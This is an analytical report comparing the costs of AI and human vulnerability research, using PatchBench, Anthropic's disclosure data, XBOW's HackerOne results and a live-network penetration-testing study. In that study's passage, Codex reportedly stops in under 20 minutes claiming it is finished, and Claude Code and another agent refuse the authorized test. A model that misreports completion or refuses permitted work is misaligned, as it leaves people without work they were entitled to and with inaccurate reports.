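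The experiment cost about $6,500 in model use for 2,343 attempts, or $2.80 each. That is $3.30 per patch that stopped the crash and $6.10 per correct patch. The $6.10 figure excludes the work of identifying the correct patches. Shen and colleagues could automate this work because they had prepared a correct fix for every task by hand and could compare how the program behaved with the AI's patch and with their own fix. A maintainer facing a new flaw has no such fix to compare against. Even with the handmade fixes, about 7% of the accepted patches that the researchers re-examined from two of the agents left part of the cause unfixed.

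Spending more per task hardly helps. Raising Codex's limit from $5 to $15 per task lifted its success rate from 59.2% to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 brought no further gain. Using a better model helps more. In the same agent software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%, although both stopped nearly every crash. A reviewer would therefore have to read about 2.3 crash-stopping patches from GPT-5 to get one correct fix, and about 1.7 from GPT-5.6 Sol. That reduces review by about a quarter, which is much less than the recent falls in the price of search.

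These tasks were harder than average, so agents should do better on ordinary flaws. People also write bad patches. Shen and colleagues had to discard some candidate tasks because the developers' official security fixes hadn't removed the cause of the flaw. A fair comparison would put human patches through the same tests, but PatchBench does not do this.

Accepted fixes are a more practical measure because they have passed a maintainer's review. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, with researchers reviewing every patch before submission. Calculating the cost per fix would also require the model bill, the reviewers' hours and the number of patches they rejected.

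### How many reported flaws get fixed

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows where findings accumulate on the way to a fix. As of November 2, 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidates in open-source software:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
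| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. More than 28,000 candidates await outside review, not counting the findings Anthropic reported directly. That is over four times as many as the outside firms have handled so far. At the rates assumed earlier, checking them would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million. This is small compared with the $100 million in credits set aside for Project Glasswing, so qualified people are probably scarcer than money. The firms have also confirmed many flaws that Anthropic has yet to report. While a flaw waits, other people may find it too. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it to them.

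Reporting flaws faster would not necessarily speed up repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to the company's May update, quoted by longform.social. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which lets outsiders confirm later that it hasn't altered the record but can't show whether an unpatched flaw was worth fixing.

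The share patched has risen since then. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws on May 22, or 6%. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. Both percentages understate the share maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers had fixed only about 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic may not know of every patch and has since removed duplicates from its totals (*About this dashboard*, Anthropic, 2026).

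## What human researchers cost, and whether the comparisons are fair

The costs given so far are all for AI. To judge whether they are low, we need to compare them with the cost of human research, for which people use at least four kinds of figures.

### Four human prices

| Price | What the buyer gets | Who pays for fruitless searching | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | One accepted report | The hunter | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
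| Salary | A tester's working time | The employer | $125,034 a year |
| Commissioned test | An examination and a written report, even if no flaws turn up | The client | $10,000–$35,000 or more |
| Working exploit | A reliable and exclusive way to break in | The seller | Up to $9 million |

The bounty range comes from DARPA, and the exploit price is the top broker's price mentioned earlier. The salary is the US average for a penetration tester, who attacks systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) use this salary as their human benchmark in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The fee for a test comes from an announcement, reposted by CIO Influence, in which the start-up XBOW advertised a cheaper AI alternative.

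Salaries and test fees are the closest of these to the cost of the work because, unlike bounties, they cover the hours in which nobody finds anything. Suppose a bounty hunter works for 100 hours, values that time at $60 an hour, and sends in five reports. Two are duplicates and the other three earn $1,000 each. The bounty is $1,000 per flaw, but the work cost $2,000 per paid flaw. A luckier hunter might spend far less than the bounty. Without records of hours worked, nobody can tell which case is typical.

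DARPA's comparison of $152 per successful task with the going rate for bounties has this problem, because only the $152 includes failed attempts. The $152 also seems to count repeated proofs of the same flaw, which a bounty programme would reject. Most of the contest's teams spent $900 to $2,700 per distinct planted flaw, which is within DARPA's range for bounties. The top of that range is also a poor match for planted flaws, because bounty programmes pay disproportionately for critical flaws and some of the planted ones were easy on purpose. The contest does support the narrower claim that someone who already has one of these systems, and code prepared for it, can run it for less than a large bounty.

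### XBOW on HackerOne

XBOW's AI system, also called XBOW, attacks web applications and reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025. Unlike DARPA's comparison, this one looks fair, because XBOW sent its reports to the same programmes as human hunters, under the same rules and for the same rewards.

The ranking doesn't measure earnings, though. HackerOne awards reputation points for the number and complexity of the bugs a hunter reports, and gives each bug an impact score from 1 to 50. According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW scored around 17, which reflects a focus on low- and medium-severity bugs. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, compared XBOW to hunters who make their living from many small bugs. The founder of another AI security company looked up XBOW's profile in early 2026 and put its bounty income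 since February 2024 at under $40,000.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the fate of its reports up to June 2025:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Most of the 303 went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which take reports but normally pay nothing. This helps explain why XBOW earned so little despite leading the ranking. Even if all of the $40,000 came from the 433 accepted reports, XBOW earned less than $93 per report on average.

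Of the 886 reports with a verdict, programmes accepted 49% as new flaws, or 72% if duplicates count as real. XBOW writes that programme owners confirmed every submission, which doesn't fit the 245 reports that ended up as informative or not applicable. The company says many of the informative reports described real flaws that a programme's rules excluded, such as flaws in another company's software. Acceptance varied a lot between programmes. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, one reader counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Disney but 3 out of 43 at AT&T, and an XBOW employee again cited the programmes' rules. The rules may well explain the gap, but a hunter earns nothing for a real flaw that they exclude, so these reports still raise the cost of each paid one.

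XBOW calls the system fully autonomous, but people did a good deal of work around it. Staff built a scoring system to pick promising targets and helped interpret each programme's rules by hand. One programme that didn't allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. The company's security team also reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne requires. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, told CyberScoop that people were involved mainly at the start, to choose and guide, and at the end, to validate.

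De Moor also said that the system had so far earned less than it cost to run. So in mid-2025, when XBOW was paid at the same rates as human hunters, it lost money, apparently even before paying its staff. This is only weak evidence against AI being cheaper at the time, because XBOW was using HackerOne to test and improve its product and sent many reports to programmes that don't pay. Many human hunters might also lose money if they charged for all their hours. Models have also become much cheaper since then.

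The hunters' main objection was that XBOW found easy bugs. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, called its finds "surface material". Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd said that tools like XBOW find flaws that vary widely in impact but are fairly easy to test for and confirm automatically. De Moor disputed Koran's description, and XBOW's figures give him some support. Over 90 days, programme owners rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third were high or critical.

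Ellis's point about confirmation is better supported, because XBOW relies on confirming what it finds. Its "validators" automatically check each finding. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in a visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in a real browser and checks whether the script runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credits the company's success to such checks, and NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes his warning "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". De Moor put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. These checks save reviewers' time, but they can't confirm flaws in business logic, where every step works as programmed but the result is something the owner never intended.

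Others objected to ranking a venture-funded company against individuals. HackerOne responded by listing the two separately, as its *Hacking in the Age of AI* explains.

In August 2025, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) announced that XBOW's system had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and that the company would stop pursuing the ranking. XBOW has since concentrated on selling tests, so the relevant human price is now the fee for a manual test. News coverage of XBOW's ranking put that fee at about $18,000. In November 2025, XBOW announced single tests from $6,000, though the copy of the announcement on its own site gives $4,000.

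This is a better comparison than DARPA's because both figures are prices for a test. Taken at face value, the AI test costs less than a quarter as much. But AWS Marketplace's *XBOW Lightspeed* describes the $4,000 test as suited to "smaller, lightweight applications", while the $18,000 is an average over systems of all sizes. Large customers instead buy credits, in packages listed on AWS Marketplace at $50,000. The price may also be below XBOW's full cost, since its investors may accept losses while it grows. They valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026).

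The two tests are also different products. XBOW (2026) concedes that AI struggles to apply business logic and context as human testers can. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity combines XBOW's tests with work by its own experts "where judgment matters most", and sells the two together. XBOW does not seem to have published how much it spends on computing and staff time per confirmed vulnerability.

### People and agents on one network

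Lin and colleagues made the closest direct comparison so far. They had ten professional testers and several AI agents search for vulnerabilities in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each tester received a flat fee of $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and could do up to ten hours of active work. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the testers, and most received the same instructions.

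The researchers also built an agent system called ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a task list and sends out sub-agents, up to eight at once in this study, each with a prompt written for its task. Another module tries to reproduce every finding before submitting it. When the context fills up, the system summarises its progress and starts a new session, which lets it work for many hours. OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, reporting that it was finished.

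Each finding scored points for technical difficulty and severity. ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second, behind one person and ahead of nine others. With GPT-5 alone, it came seventh of the fifteen entries that scored. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and a third agent stalled early.

The mixed version cost $59 an hour in model use and the GPT-5 version $18. The average tester's salary comes to about $60 an hour, so Lin and colleagues conclude that systems like ARTEMIS are already competitive. Their data also allow a rough cost per valid finding over ten hours:

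| Searcher | Valid findings | Invalid reports | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 45% | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 18% | $590 | $66 |
| Average tester, at average salary | 6.9 | 3% | $601 | $87 |
| Average tester, at the study's fee | 6.9 | 3% | $2,000 | $290 |

The mixed version costs either about 25% less than a person or more than 75% less, depending on which human price is used. The two best human finders had 13 valid findings each. At the average salary, that is $46 per finding, which is less than the mixed version costs.

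The hourly figures for ARTEMIS cover only model use, not engineering, the work of rejecting false reports, or supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. If one supervisor cost as much as a tester, both versions of ARTEMIS would cost about $130 per valid finding, more than for an average salaried tester. That estimate is probably too high, because the supervisors in the study were students, and one person could perhaps watch several agents. The testers' salary leaves out benefits, equipment and management, but it also pays for work that ARTEMIS didn't do, such as agreeing the scope with a client.

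The agents and people also missed different things. Eight of the ten testers found a way to run commands on Windows machines through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS has trouble with graphical interfaces, so it reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful, because the server returned "200 OK" while sending it back to the login page. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the testers got into. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't open the page. The testers gave up, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that connected anyway.

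Together the ten people found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two people found. That works out to $408 per vulnerability at the study's fee, or $123 at the average salary. Ten runs of ARTEMIS might mostly find the same flaws, which could shrink the agent's advantage. The samples are too small for statistical tests, and ten hours is short compared with the one to two weeks that most commissioned tests last. But the models date from 2025, so today's agents would probably do better.

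Another approach is to value an agent's work at human prices. BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures agents' results on real systems in dollars. In late 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that leading models scored around 50% or below on its vulnerability detection task. A dollar score usefully gives more weight to flaws that buyers care about, but it measures what the finds might be worth before subtracting the cost of the runs. Using it also means assuming that bounties would stay the same if agents could collect them in bulk.

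### Are the bugs alike?

A low cost per flaw would mean little if AI mostly found flaws that don't matter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that were probably found by AI with other published flaws. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that 50% of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others.

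This leaves about 3% above medium risk in both groups, so AI's finds seem to include fewer minor flaws but no larger a share of the most dangerous ones. Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers often point their agents at critical infrastructure. It also says that public data undercount AI's finds. The comparison group is every other published flaw, including many that nobody would pay for, so the figures can't show that AI's finds match the ones that earn human hunters large bounties.

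Some bugs found by AI clearly matter. An AI system from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an attacker run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week.

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined VulnCheck's record of Anthropic's disclosures with a Berkeley list of AI-assisted finds. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities. Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws found by AI.

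The two rates are calculated differently. The 1.4% is the number of flaws that became known as exploited in the first half of 2026, including old ones, divided by the number of flaws published in that period. The 1.3% is the share of one set of flaws known to have been exploited so far. Many of those flaws are recent, and the rate will rise if attackers exploit more of them. It is also based on only 14 cases, so chance could have moved it a good deal. Exploitation is an imperfect measure of value, because a dangerous flaw may never be exploited if everyone patches it in time. The evidence gives no strong reason to discount AI's finds as a group, but a buyer would still have to compare severity flaw by flaw.

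### When the hunters use AI too

All these comparisons treat human research as separate from AI, but the two are increasingly mixed. Wordfence, which runs a bug bounty programme for WordPress software, began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether they had used AI. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by spring. Researchers have little reason to lie, since the pay is the same either way. But "some form of AI" could mean anything from help with a script to a fully automatic search, so the figure is little help in judging how much human work remains.

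Wordfence therefore now mostly pays bounties for work that people do with AI. If an AI company compares its search cost with one of those bounties, it is partly comparing AI with AI-assisted research.

Cheaper search should eventually push bounties down, at least for easy flaws. Sprague, whose company HackerOne makes its money from bounty programmes, reports that this is happening for routine ones. Researchers still earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. Sprague argues that payouts would be falling if AI were displacing people, but total payouts can rise while the average bounty falls. If the number of paid reports grew by 50%, a 25% rise in payments would mean that the average bounty fell by about 17%. Wordfence's submissions grew by 453% from October 2025, which suggests that the volume of reports could easily have grown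 faster than payments elsewhere too. Some of the money probably also went to people whose AI did most of the searching.

YesWeHack, another bounty platform, points out in *They said AI would kill Bug Bounty. The data says otherwise* (2026) that buyers of AI testing pay for failed searches, while buyers of bounty reports don't. That is an advantage for the buyer, but it doesn't make the flaw cheaper to find, because the hunters pay for the failed AI runs instead. YesWeHack also shows that valid high and critical findings rose as better models came out, and credits hunters' use of AI, but more customers or more hunters could produce the same rise.

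AI systems also rely on human work. SecurityBrief reports that Google Cloud's bug-finding agents follow rules written by consultants at Mandiant, its security firm, and that people check the findings to remove false positives. The human professionals in Lin and colleagues' study, meanwhile, all started with automated scanners, and the best of them carefully checked the output by hand. Bounty platforms and AI companies rarely publish how many hours of skilled work each confirmed flaw takes.
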